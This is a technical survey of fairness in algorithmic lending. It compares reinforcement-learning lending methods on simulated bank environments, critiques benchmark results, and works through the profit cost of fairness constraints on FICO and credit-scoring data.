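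Approval clearly does not measure benefit in one of the three cases, where Blandin and Kash assume that repaying a loan exhausts the finances of disadvantaged borrowers. These borrowers' scores therefore fall whether they repay or default. Every approval in that group still counts as a benefit under the individual reward of 1, even though no loan can raise the borrower's score.

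## Lending policies trained with deep reinforcement learning

The linear program requires a list of every state, and the cross-entropy search requires policies that can be described by a few numbers. Most later researchers use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network uses what the lender knows about an applicant to compute a probability of approval. The network can have thousands of weights. Training changes them slightly after each batch of simulated loans, so that the lender more often repeats decisions that turned out better than expected.

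The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the lender usually does in that state. For the untested borrower in the earlier example, approving is worth 1.19 and refusing 1.07. A lender that decides by coin toss this year can expect 1.13, so approving has an advantage of +0.06 and refusing −0.06. A *policy gradient* method makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Most of the methods below build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that also limits how far one update can move the policy.

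### The shared lending environment

Nearly all of this work uses one simulated bank. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) presents the simulation software and summarises the results of D'Amour and others, who used it to run the one-decision model from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* for many decisions. Applicants arrive one at a time, and the bank sees each one's group and credit score. One group starts with lower scores. If the bank approves a loan, its cash rises or falls depending on whether the applicant repays. Repayment also raises the borrower's score and default lowers it, and the same people can apply again later.

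Later studies change the details. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, simulate 1,000 people and 10,000 decisions, so each person applies ten times on average. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default, and the borrower's score moves by one point:

| Credit score | Repayment probability | Bank's expected profit | Expected change in score |
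|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 6 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 7 | 0.9 | +0.8 | −0.1 |

The last column breaks its pattern at the two ends because scores cannot go below 1 or above 7.

In this environment, the bank gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, so it is in effect charging 100% interest. It breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.5, compared with 0.852 for the lender in Wen and colleagues' model, so risky loans cost it much less. Also unlike in that model, a loan can make people more reliable on average, as it does for those with a score of 4. This gives the bank a reason to lend more than it would if it considered only the profit from a single loan.

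### What the first two lenders did

D'Amour and others compared two lenders that set score cutoffs to maximise profit on the current decision. One of them must also equalise *true positive rates* across groups, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. A group's true positive rate is the share the lender approves among its applicants who would repay. Neither lender considers how a loan will affect later applications.

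The equal opportunity lender gave the disadvantaged group many more loans, sometimes by using a lower cutoff for that group. Srinivasan reports that this was overlending. The group's credit scores fell, and the gap in scores ended up wider than under the profit-maximising lender. Whether the group was better off depends on whether one looks at loans or credit scores.

The gap does not always widen, though. In Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' version, the same kind of equal opportunity lender left a smaller credit gap than the profit-maximising one, 2.71 points against 3.08. The gap here is how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other's. The table above suggests why results can differ between the two versions. Additional loans lower scores on average for people with a score of 2 and raise them for people with a score of 4, so the outcome depends on the additional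 borrowers' scores.

D'Amour and others also found that true positive rates can be equal across groups at every step and still differ over the whole run. Suppose a lender approves 50% of would-be repayers in each group in the first year and 90% in the second. Group 1 has 100 would-be repayers in the first year and 20 in the second, while group 2 has 20 and then 100. Over both years, the lender approves 68 of 120 in group 1 (57%) and 100 of 120 in group 2 (83%).

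### What each method tries to equalise

Because step-by-step and long-run equality can come apart, it matters which one a study measures. The lenders compared below pursue different goals:

| Lender | What it tries to equalise between groups |
|---|---|
| Short-sighted equal opportunity | True positive rate at each step |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | The bank's expected long-run profit |
| PPO with an advantage penalty | True positive rate over all decisions so far |
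| ELBERT | True positive rate over the whole run |
| Bisimulation method | The bank's reward, and the applicants' next scores |

None of them targets equal approval rates, the main constraint in Wen and colleagues' model. The second comes from Satija and others (2023), who also call it demographic parity, but it compares what the bank earns from each group rather than what applicants receive. A bank that approves everyone meets Wen and colleagues' constraint but still earns more from the group with higher scores.

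Hu and others (2024) train lenders under short-term and long-term constraints together, a combination that can be very restrictive. If the lender in the two-year example had to equalise true positive rates exactly, both within each year and over the two years combined, it would have to approve the same share of would-be repayers in both years.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, argue for measuring the gap between groups over the whole run, and criticise earlier work for adding up the gaps from separate periods. In their example, a bank first refuses one blue applicant and 100 red ones, then approves 100 blue applicants and one red one. The gap in approval rates is zero in each period, but overall the bank has approved 99% of blue applicants and 1% of red ones.

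They include Wen and colleagues' work among the studies with this flaw. But the criticism doesn't apply to the loan model, where everyone applies every year. Because the number of applicants in each group never changes, averaging the yearly rates gives the same result as pooling the applications, as long as both use the same discounting.

### A price on the gap

The most direct way to put a constraint into training is to charge the lender for breaking it. In the Lagrangian method, the lender maximises

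profit − λ × (gap − ε),

where the multiplier λ is the charge per unit of gap and ε is the tolerance. Nobody knows the right charge in advance, so training adjusts it along with the policy:

λ ← max(0, λ + *k* × (gap − ε)),

where *k* is a small step size. The charge rises and falls with the gap, like the adjustable weight in Eutopia.

At the best fair policy, λ equals the shadow price of the constraint. In the earlier one-year example with equal-sized groups, that price was 0.07. With ε = 0.1 and *k* = 0.05, a gap of 0.30 raises λ by 0.01 per update, so λ reaches 0.07 after seven updates. The lender earns most by leaving the gap at 0.30 when λ is below 0.07 and by closing it completely when λ is above 0.07. A lender that always chose the best policy for the current λ would therefore jump between these extremes and never settle at a gap of 0.1. Neural networks change more gradually, but the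 same problem can make training unstable.

### A penalty on the advantage

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, want to avoid choosing a price for unfairness in the reward. They leave the reward alone and change the advantage, *A*, that PPO uses to update the policy:

*A*′ = β₀*A* + β₁ min(0, ω − Δₜ) + β₂ min(0, Δₜ − Δₜ₊₁).

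Here Δₜ is the gap in true positive rates over all decisions up to time *t*, and ω is the gap that the lender may tolerate. The second term is a penalty for being over the limit. The third applies only while the lender is over the limit, and penalises a decision that makes the gap grow. For lending, they set β₀ to 1 and the other two weights to 0.5. (The weights still set a trade-off between profit and fairness, so someone has to choose a price after all.)

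If ω is 0.05 and a decision raises the gap from 0.20 to 0.21, the second term is 0.5 × (−0.15) = −0.075 and the third is 0.5 × (−0.01) = −0.005. The second term is much larger, but it depends only on the gap before the decision, so it lowers the advantage of approving and refusing by the same amount and gives the lender no reason to prefer either. In the basic policy gradient formula, its effect averages out to zero. PPO's limits on updates and Yu and colleagues' rescaling of each term complicate this a little, but most of the two terms' effect on what the lender learns has to come from the third.

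If the disadvantaged group is behind, the fairness term penalises the bank for refusing applicants in that group who would repay. It also penalises the bank for approving such applicants in the other group, which creates pressure to level down.

Xu and colleagues object that the penalty accounts for effects only one step ahead, while a loan can affect the gap much later through the borrower's score. They add that the gap depends on the whole history of decisions, not just the current state. The network's only inputs are the applicant's score and group, so its decisions cannot respond to the current size of the gap.

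### Loans supplied and loans deserved

Xu and colleagues' own method, ELBERT, looks at the whole run. For each group, it divides *supply*, the total number of loans to people who would repay, by *demand*, the total number of applications from people who would repay. They call the result the long-term benefit rate. If the two groups' rates are *z*₁ and *z*₂, the lender maximises

profit − α(*z*₁ − *z*₂)².

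Squaring the gap penalizes large gaps much more than small ones. With the α of 200,000 used for lending, a gap of 0.16 lowers the reward by 5,120, while a gap of 0.02 lowers it by 80.

A long-term benefit rate is one sum divided by another, and the lender's decisions affect both. The exact method ran into the same difficulty when people could change groups. Standard reinforcement learning methods also expect rewards that add up over time. Xu and colleagues get around this with the rule for differentiating a quotient, which turns the gradient of each ratio into gradients of ordinary sums. The lender then uses PPO with the advantage

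*A*′ = *A* − 2α(*z*₁ − *z*₂) × [(*a*₁ − *z*₁*b*₁)/*D*₁ − (*a*₂ − *z*₂*b*₂)/*D*₂].

For each group, *a* is the action's advantage measured in supply, *b* is its advantage measured in demand, and *D* is the group's expected total demand.

For example, suppose the bank expects to serve 60 of 100 would-be repayers in group 2, and a decision will lead to one more, whom the bank will approve. The formula gives an increase of (1 − 0.6)/100 = 0.004 in the group's rate, which agrees with the new rate of 61/101, or about 0.604. If the bank won't approve the additional person, the rate falls to 60/101, or about 0.594.

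In that second case the bank has helped somebody become creditworthy, but the measure counts it as a loss. A bank could also improve a group's rate by keeping demand down, since 60 out of 80 is a higher rate than 60 out of 100. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding a reward for demand. In their lending test, the fairness methods reduced demand slightly in the disadvantaged group, while supply rose a lot.

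### Changing what the lender is paid and what it sees

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues change the problem that the learning algorithm solves rather than the algorithm itself. They argue that a bank may not want to impose a fairness constraint on itself, but a regulator can change the bank's incentives.

The method uses a *bisimulation metric*, which defines the distance between two applicants as the difference in the reward they bring the bank, plus the discounted distance between the situations they are likely to be in next. If this distance is small, the two applicants have nearly the same long-run value to the bank.

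The method pairs applicants who hold the same rank in their own groups, such as the median applicant in each, and learns a correction to the bank's reward that evens out the rewards within each pair. Suppose the median scores are 5 and 3, so the bank's expected profits are 0.4 and 0. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward for the first loan and adding 0.2 to the reward for the second would make both worth 0.2, and a bank that maximises the corrected reward would approve both. Subtracting 0.4 from the first would also remove the difference, but the bank would then have no reason to make either loan, so the method doesn't in itself rule out levelling down.

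A fuller version also changes the scores the bank sees. In the tests, it learned to raise the disadvantaged group's displayed scores by more after a repayment and lower them by less after a default. The true scores and repayment probabilities stayed the same. Changing the displayed scores made little difference to the lending results.

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues present a proof that minimising the metric produces equal returns from the two groups. But the method minimises it for the corrected rewards, so the bank's actual profits from the groups can remain unequal. If the advantaged group's scores are higher at every rank, the final credit gap of 2.24 points in their main test means a difference of about 0.22 in repayment probability, or 0.45 in profit per loan.

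### A benchmark that rewards approving everyone

They also ran the most useful comparison of these methods. They tuned every learning method by trying many settings, trained each one ten times, and tested it in two versions of the environment. In the first, repayment depends only on the credit score, as in the table of scores above. In the second, it also depends on a personal trait that the bank cannot see. DQN in the results is a second standard learning method, which estimates the long-run reward of each action and takes the better one:

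| Lender | Profit, score only | True positive rate, group 1 | True positive rate, group 2 | Final credit gap | Profit, hidden trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | 3,869 | 95% | 42% | 3.02 | 2,013 |
| DQN, profit only | 3,849 | 97% | 40% | 3.05 | 2,131 |
| Short-sighted, profit only | 3,671 | 92% | 32% | 3.08 | 1,840 |
| Short-sighted, equal opportunity | 3,794 | 83% | 73% | 2.71 | 1,972 |
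| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 3,440 | 94% | 72% | 2.52 | 2,008 |
| PPO with an advantage penalty | 3,366 | 87% | 84% | 2.31 | 1,916 |
| ELBERT | 3,636 | 100% | 98% | 2.28 | 2,111 |
| PPO with bisimulation | 3,583 | 100% | 100% | 2.24 | 2,116 |

(The middle three columns are for the score-only version.)

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues conclude that their bisimulation method matches or surpasses ELBERT, the strongest earlier method. But the 100% figures mean that the bisimulation lender has learned to approve practically everyone, and ELBERT has come very close to doing the same. Even people with the lowest score repay 30% of the time, and the bank can't tell in advance which of them will, so it can approve every would-be repayer only by approving practically everyone.

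Approving everyone is always fair in this sense and requires no training. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues didn't include it as a baseline, so their results don't show that either method can find a fair policy when approving everyone would lose money. Here it doesn't lose money, because the interest rate is 100%. The bisimulation lender's profit of 0.358 per decision implies that about 68% of its borrowers repay. At the interest rate in Wen and colleagues' simulation, the same loans would lose about 0.20 each.

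The rules also largely explain the narrower credit gap. If the bank approves everyone, scores move in the same way in both groups. Scores at the top of the scale can only fall and those at the bottom can only rise, so any initial gap would eventually disappear.

The two methods with explicit penalties earned less profit and were much less consistent. The advantage-penalty lender's average profit had a 95% margin of 433 in the first version and 499 in the second, where the margin was about a quarter of the average profit. The Lagrangian lender's average gap in true positive rates was 0.25, with a margin of 0.16.

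Results from different papers are hard to combine, even when the method and environment have the same names. Xu and colleagues report a gap of 0.02 for ELBERT in lending, 87.5% less than for PPO without a fairness term, which implies a gap of 0.16 for PPO. In Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' score-only version, PPO's gap was 0.54.

### When a constrained lender earns more

In a 2022 paper, Yu and colleagues compared two lenders that aimed only for profit with several that also had a fairness term. Surprisingly, all but one of the fairness-constrained lenders earned more than both unconstrained ones. The lender with the advantage penalty had to learn from experience, yet it earned more than the short-sighted equal opportunity lender, which knew the true repayment probabilities. The researchers noticed that profit roughly followed the number of loans, and suggested that lenders who make more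 loans are more willing to take risks for higher rewards.

A fairness constraint can't raise the maximum profit, because it only removes policies that a lender could otherwise choose. The result therefore means that the unconstrained lenders did not find the most profitable policy.

One of them was designed to consider only the immediate profit from each loan. A loan to someone with a score of 2 loses 0.2 on average, so that lender refuses it. But if the borrower repays and moves up the scale, later loans can earn much more. Under the rules in the table of scores, and with no discounting, the loan is worth making if the borrower will apply at least six times, counting this one. Someone with a score of 1 would need to apply nearly 20 times. Since people apply ten times on average, a lender that considers future profit should lend to many people with a score of 2 early in the run.

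An equal opportunity constraint can push a short-sighted lender towards such loans by accident. This probably explains why the constrained short-sighted lender in the results above earned more than the unconstrained one (3,794 against 3,671), although the margins of error overlap slightly. The difference is clearer in the version with the hidden trait.

The other unconstrained lender used PPO, which takes future rewards into account, but perhaps not far enough ahead. With 1,000 people in the pool, a given borrower makes only one in every 1,000 applications. If the discount factor is 0.99 per decision, a common choice, the discounted number of times that a borrower will return is about 0.1, so the lender has almost no reason to invest in the borrower's score. At 0.9999, the number is about 6 over a run of 10,000 decisions. Yu and colleagues trained on discounted rewards but compared the banks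 by their cash, so a lender could have earned high discounted rewards and still ended with less cash than another.

Poor training is another possibility, and the later comparison supports it. When Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues tuned the methods, the order reversed in the score-only version. PPO without a constraint earned the most, and the lender with the advantage penalty earned 13% less. In the version with the hidden trait, PPO earned about 5% less than the lender that approved practically everyone. The margins overlap here too, but DQN found a policy that earned 2,131, so PPO probably missed a more profitable policy.

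The constrained lenders' extra profit therefore came from lending more, but that doesn't explain why the unconstrained lenders didn't earn it too. More lending also doesn't always raise profit. In the score-only version, approving almost everyone earned 7% less than PPO's more selective policy.

Xu and colleagues found that a larger α raised the bank's reward in lending, and concluded that whether reward trades off against bias depends on the environment. The trade-off can be zero, but if training found the best policy for each α, a larger α could never raise the reward, so an increase is a sign that training fell short. A fairness term could still help in practice by making the lender try loans it would otherwise have ruled out too early. Anyone who uses such results to measure the cost of fairness should compare each fair lender with the most profitable lender found by any method, not just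 the one labelled "unconstrained".

The exception in Yu and colleagues' test was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits each update to a small change that it predicts will respect the constraint. Its lender was among the fairest but failed to make a profit. Yu and colleagues don't explain this in detail, but the lender may have refused nearly everybody, which would leave it with little income and true positive rates close to zero in both groups. CPO did well in one of their other environments, so this failure doesn't show that the method is useless.

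### Newer tests and environments

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) retests the older methods in a lending environment with ten credit scores, again measuring fairness by true positive rates. PPO, the advantage penalty, ELBERT and another constrained method, FOCOPS, all earned similar rewards, although only PPO is trained purely for profit. A new method, SELLF, earned more. It is designed for lenders that never find out whether refused applicants would have repaid, information the older methods can take from the simulator. SELLF's higher reward suggests that PPO still hadn't found the most profitable policy.

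*MAFE* (2025) provides environments with several decision makers rather than one, each with different information about the same people. For example, an employer setting salaries may know someone's undergraduate grades, but a university deciding on admission can't, because the applicant doesn't have any yet. Having several decision makers makes the environments more realistic for studying lending, since an applicant's ability to repay depends partly on earlier decisions by schools and employers.

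Palit and colleagues criticise most earlier work for treating the population as passive. This is only partly fair to the shared lending environment. Loans there change credit scores, but in the versions that Yu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used, both groups keep applying at the same rate whatever the bank does, unlike in Eutopia.

A lender can satisfy Eutopia's measure of equal opportunity while turning away women who are just as likely to repay as the men it approves. Palit and colleagues use census data to predict each person's chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and count people as creditworthy if that chance is at least 50%. They set default probabilities separately, based on each person's wealth rank within their own group. A man and a woman at the same rank are therefore equally likely to repay, but he may count as creditworthy while she doesn't, because the men start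 out richer.

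## How much profit equal access costs

The *price of fairness* is the share of maximum profit that a lender loses by meeting a fairness constraint:

price of fairness = 1 − (profit of the best fair policy) / (profit of the best policy overall).

In the earlier one-year example with equal-sized groups, exact parity lowers profit from 0.091 to 0.070 per applicant, so the price is 23%. The formula must compare the most profitable policy without the constraint to the most profitable policy that meets it. If the lender uses a poor method to meet the constraint, the price also includes the profit lost to that method. If the unconstrained policy is badly trained, the price can be negative, as it would have been in some of the deep learning comparisons.

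### What moves the price

The price depends on much more than the fairness rule. These are the results of changing one feature of the example at a time:

| Version of the example | Price of parity |
|---|---|
| Original (equal-sized groups, one year, no tolerance) | 23% |
| Tolerance of 0.1 | 15% |
| 70% of the minority are low-risk, instead of 50% | 7% |
| Minority makes up 30% of applicants, instead of half | 14% |
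| Lender recovers half the principal after a default | 1% |
| Two years, in which high-risk borrowers who repay become low-risk | 7% |
| Lender knows exactly who will repay | 4% |

Changing the cost of a default has the largest effect. In the original setup, a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns, and the average loan to a high-risk applicant loses 0.16. If the lender recovers half its money after a default, the same loan loses 0.01, so approving more minority applicants costs almost nothing.

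The cost of equal access has no useful meaning when lending is unprofitable. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (Bansal, 2025) compared several lending models on synthetic data, and all of them lost money when the interest rate was 10% and the lender lost 70% of the loan on each default. The best policy was to refuse everyone, which already gives all groups equal access.

Better risk estimates reduce the cost of parity in the example, but they can also increase it. In the distributions that Wen and colleagues fitted to credit-score data, a lender that knows every applicant's repayment probability and makes a single decision loses about 23% of its profit under exact parity. If it knew exactly who would repay, it would lose about 27% under exact parity and nothing under equal opportunity. It would want to approve the 76% of the majority and the 50% of the minority who repay, and the most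 profitable way to equalise those rates is to refuse a third of the majority applicants who would repay.

A fairness constraint can raise profit when estimates are poor. *Learning Fair Demand Models*, a 2026 paper on pricing rather than loan approval, shows that a fairness constraint on the estimates can make them more accurate. This benefit disappears if the estimates are already accurate.

### The price on FICO data

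Hardt and colleagues calculated the price for a lender that makes one decision about each applicant, using the credit scores of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans. The lender breaks even on applicants who have an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a default costs it about 4.6 times what a good loan earns. The most profitable policy uses a separate cutoff for each group, because people with the same score default at different rates in different groups. The other rules earn less:

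| Rule | Share of maximum profit | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everybody | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 7.2% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 30.2% |

*Equalised odds* is a stricter version of equal opportunity. It requires approval rates to be equal across groups both among people who would repay and among people who would default. FICO scores predict default more accurately for white applicants than for the other groups, but under equalised odds the lender can't use that extra accuracy. It has to treat every group's scores as if they were only as informative as those of the group that is hardest to predict, so even a very small group can make the rule expensive.

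Equal opportunity costs much less because it lets the lender use its better information about white applicants. Hardt and colleagues also like that it gives the lender an incentive to improve its predictions. A lender interested only in profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group, and good borrowers in that group then go without loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of good borrowers in every group, so its own poor predictions cost it money.

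Hardt and colleagues count falling behind on any account as a default, so their profit figures don't describe an actual loan portfolio. They chose this broader measure because it shows the differences between the fairness rules more clearly. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, 18% of people fall behind on an account, but only about 2% of new loans default. A lender that broke even at a 2% default rate would lose 49 times as much on a default as it earned on a good loan, and its prices could be very different.

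### Why the loan simulation gave a smaller price

In Wen and colleagues' simulation, demographic parity appeared to cost only 0.3% of the lender's reward, or about 7% after subtracting the constant that they probably added. Even 7% is far below 30%. The fitted distributions help to explain the difference, because they make it possible to change the assumptions one by one:

| Setting | Price of demographic parity |
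|---|---|
| FICO data, four groups, one decision, exact parity | 30% |
| Fitted distributions, two groups, one decision, exact parity | 23% |
| Fitted distributions, two groups, one decision, tolerance of 0.1 | 11% |
| Simulation, two groups, 50 decisions, tolerance of 0.1 | about 7% |

The tolerance has the largest effect on lost profit. It lets the fully informed lender approve 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority, instead of about 45% of both. This halves the loss, because the lender can skip the worst of the additional minority loans and keep the best of the majority customers it would otherwise refuse.

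The final drop, from 11% to a rough estimate of 7%, probably comes from repeated decisions, because a loan made for parity also gives the lender information and avoids the harm of a refusal.

Wen and colleagues' lender loses 5.8 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, compared with 4.6 times for Hardt and colleagues' lender. Using the lower ratio with the fitted distributions would reduce the cost of exact parity from 23% to about 19%, so the different profit assumptions don't explain why Hardt and colleagues' figure is higher, at 30%. The remaining gap must come from how the two papers represent the population. Hardt and colleagues equalise four groups instead of two and use the score data directly instead of a fitted curve.

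### Profit on other credit data

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, measured profit on seven sets of real credit data, with between 1,000 and 307,511 applicants each. They compared applicants under 25 with older ones, so their results don't show what racial equality would cost. The younger group made up between 2% and 20% of applicants. They tried eight ways of making a credit-scoring model fairer and averaged the results over the seven data sets:

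| Method | What it does | Profit lost | Change in approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | Penalises predictions that depend on the group | 4% | −12% |
| Meta fair algorithm | Limits the ratio between the groups on a chosen measure | 7% | +7% |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters applicants' data to hide the group | 11% | −5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains the model to defeat a second model that guesses the group | 14% | −9% |
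| Reweighing | Rebalances groups and outcomes in the training data | 23% | −66% |
| Platt scaling | Recalibrates scores separately in each group | 27% | +85% |
| Reject option | Changes uncertain decisions in favour of the younger group | 31% | −75% |
| Equalised odds | Adjusts cutoffs to equalise error rates | 60% | −26% |

Two of these methods lowered profit and widened the gap. The last method lost almost twice as much profit as the reject option and closed much less of the gap. So most of these percentages are higher than the share of profit a lender would have to give up to be just as fair. They can still help a lender choose among existing methods.

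Kozodoi and colleagues get a better estimate of the cost by comparing only those of their models for which no other model was both fairer and more profitable. They measure unfairness here as the average difference between the groups' error rates. Bringing that difference below 0.2 cost 4.91% of profit on average, and eliminating it cost more than 35%. The 4.91% figure is encouraging, but 0.2 is a generous limit. They also picked the best models by their results on the test data, where some will have done well by luck, so a lender that had to choose in advance would probably lose more profit.

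Their economic assumptions are also quite favourable to lending. A repaid loan earns 26.64% of the principal. After a default, the lender loses nothing in 55% of cases, everything in 10%, and an amount spread evenly between the two in the rest. The average loss after a default is therefore 27.5% of the principal, about the same as the gain from a repaid loan. This lender would break even at a repayment probability of about 0.51, compared with 0.852 in Wen and colleagues' model.

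However, their profit formula makes the percentages look larger because it counts missed interest twice. When the lender refuses someone who would have repaid, it earns no interest on that loan, and the formula then subtracts the same interest again. Leaving defaults aside, suppose a fairness rule lowers the approval rate among good customers from 90% to 80%. Interest income falls by 11%, but measured profit falls by 25%, from 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

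Later work on credit data has looked at other costs. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes research on a large British data set in which machine learning improved predictions without systematically making them less fair. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) measures cost as a loan portfolio's expected losses from default and the capital a bank must hold against unexpected losses.

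Two policies that reduce profit by similar amounts can have very different expected losses. In the original one-year example, refusing more of the majority (levelling down) reduces profit by 23%, and approving more of the minority reduces it by 26%. Expected losses fall by 23% under the first policy, because the lender makes fewer loans, but more than double under the second. Someone who looked only at expected losses would therefore see levelling down as an improvement and lending to more people as a serious risk.

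### Whether patience makes fairness free

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study the price theoretically. Like *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, they measure a loan's effect on the borrower by the change in credit score. Jabbari and Wang sort applicants by what a loan is expected to do to the lender's profit and to the applicant's score:

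| Category | Lender's expected profit | Applicant's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | Gain | Rises |
| Extractive | Gain | Falls |
| Investment | Loss | Rises |
| Unprofitable and degrading | Loss | Falls |

They assume that the lender's cutoff is at least as high as the borrower's, so nobody is in the extractive category. The investment category consists of the people between the two cutoffs.

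A policy is fair in this model if the groups' average credit scores differ by at most a tolerance α after the lender's decisions. Jabbari and Wang define the price as the worst case over all possible populations and payoffs, so it shows the most a lender could pay rather than what a typical lender would pay.

With a single decision, the worst case is very bad. Suppose 99% of each group never repay. The other 1% of group A always repay, and the other 1% of group B have scores one point lower and repay half the time. The lender gains 1 from repayment and loses 1 from default, and the borrower's score moves by 10 points either way. The groups are almost identical, with average scores only 0.01 points apart. But lending to the good applicants in group A raises that group's average by 0.1 points, while lending to the corresponding applicants in group B leaves its average unchanged. If α is 0.02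 points, the lender can approve only a tenth of its good customers, and the price is 90%. (Jabbari and Wang don't let the lender make loans in the unprofitable and degrading category, so it can't close the gap by damaging group A's credit.)

The price can get arbitrarily close to 100% in this way, but only if the tolerance is even smaller than the difference between the groups. A lender that maximises profit on one decision treats people with the same score alike. If the groups would match after changing the scores of only 1% of the people in one group, such a lender can't make the groups' average scores differ by more than 1% of the score range, so a tolerance of that size would cost nothing. In the example, the price falls to zero once α reaches 0.11 points.

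When a lender makes many decisions, it can do much better with a simple policy of approving everyone in the profitable and investment categories and lending to them until they default. It loses money on borrowers in the investment category at first, but their scores rise on average, and those who keep repaying eventually reach the top score and become as profitable as anyone else. The early losses are finite and the later profits continue indefinitely, so the losses become a negligible share of the total.

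However, scores rise only on average, and an unlucky borrower can default early and never recover. Jabbari and Wang deal with this by assuming that each repaid loan cuts the chance of default on the next one to at most a third of what it was. If 1% of borrowers default on their first loan, at most another 0.33% default on the second, then 0.11%, and so on. In total, no more than about 1.5% default, and everyone else reaches the top score. The profit lost to equal access in the long run is therefore at most proportional to the initial chance of default.

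This result needs other strong assumptions, and one of them nearly removes the investment category. Everyone the policy lends to must have a chance of default of at most β/(*N* × top score), where β is group A's advantage in points and *N* is a large constant. With a top score of 100, an advantage of 20 points and an *N* of only 10, these borrowers must repay at least 98% of the time. At a break-even cutoff of 0.852, they are all profitable from the first loan. A loan to one of them would be an investment only if a default cost the lender more than 49 times what a repaid loan earned.

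Equal access also costs the lender little profit because the fairness constraint is loose. A patient lender that cared only about profit would want to bring the same people to the top score as a fair lender would. The theorem's tolerance is meant to be large enough that this policy already counts as fair.

Jabbari and Wang prove a second version in which the chance of default can be higher. In this version, the lender makes many loans to each person before each score update, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out. With the score changes in their simulation and 100 rounds, the lender would need to make about 370 loans per update.

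They also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy, which in this simulation approved applicants whose scores were expected to rise, reduced the gap in average scores and earned more than the three alternatives. One alternative maximised only immediate profit, and the other two limited the gap between the groups at each step. The comparison did not include a lender that considered future profit and had no fairness constraint, so it does not measure the price of fairness.

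The simulation shows how patient a lender would have to be. As printed, its parameters have the lender losing 2 and the borrower losing 14 points on a default, which contradicts the assumption about the two cutoffs. The numbers were probably swapped, because Jabbari and Wang say both losses are larger in their high-risk version, where they are 20 and 10. With the numbers swapped, the lender breaks even at a score of 87.5, while an average member of group B starts at 70. If that person's score rose at the expected rate, they would need about 16 loans to reach the lender's cutoff. By then, the lender would have lost as much on them as it earns on 13 repaid loans, and it would take about 34 rounds in total to recover the money. With discounting, the investment would be worthwhile only at a discount factor above about 0.96.

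### Equal scores are not equal access

Jabbari and Wang's result concerns average credit scores, so it doesn't show that equal approval rates become cheap in the long run. Suppose 10% of group A and 40% of group B are in the unprofitable and degrading category, with a score of 20. The investment policy never lends to them. Everyone else eventually reaches a score of 100, apart from the few who default. The lender then approves 90% of group A and 60% of group B every year, and the 30-percentage-point gap never closes.

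Even the average scores stay far apart, at 92 and 68. According to the theorem, the policy should satisfy any tolerance above roughly 8 points here, but the gap is 24. The proof doesn't account for the larger share of group A that reaches the top score. It is valid only if the excluded category makes up about the same share of both groups.

If the groups are the same size and the lender closes the access gap by refusing a third of its good customers in group A, it loses 20% of its profit every year. It could instead lend to the excluded applicants in group B, but this would cost less only if each of those loans lost less money than a loan to a top-score applicant earns. The cost doesn't fall over time, because the excluded applicants never become better borrowers.

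A longer horizon therefore lowers the cost of equal access only if lending turns people into profitable borrowers or shows that they already are. This happens in the two-year example, where the cost falls from 23% to 7%. A longer horizon can't remove the part of the cost that comes from people who would remain unprofitable however many loans they received.

### Fairness as the goal, profit as the limit

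A lender can also set a minimum profit and then be as fair as possible. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, tested this on a simulated bank. At each of 40 steps, some people in a small pool apply, and the bank chooses one of them for a loan. It gains 1 from repayment and loses 1 from default, and the borrower's repayment probability rises or falls by 0.1. The bank's reward at each step is

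−|loans made to group A so far − loans made to group B so far|,

and it pays a large penalty if its profit margin is below 10% at the end.

This reward depends on all the earlier loans, so the bank has to remember them. Alamdari and colleagues compared several kinds of memory. Their method stores how many loans one group is ahead and reuses each experience with different values of that lead. For example, if the bank makes a loan when group A is three loans ahead, it can also calculate the reward it would have received if group A had been one loan ahead. The method learned fairer policies than the alternatives, and all the methods reached the 10% margin.

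The margin may not have been very hard to meet. If it means profit per loan, the bank needs only 55% of its loans to be repaid. The experiment also equalises the number of loans rather than approval rates, so if one group had twice as many applicants as the other, its applicants would be half as likely to get a loan.

When the two approaches use the same measures of profit and fairness, they usually lead to the same policies. In the original one-year example, the highest profit for an access gap of *g* is

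0.070 + 0.07*g*, for *g* between 0 and 0.3.

A lender that maximises profit with a tolerance of 0.1 earns 0.077. A lender that minimises the gap while earning at least 0.077 must use the same policy, which has a gap of 0.1. Every other tolerance up to 0.3 also has a matching profit floor, because raising the tolerance within this range lets the lender earn strictly more.

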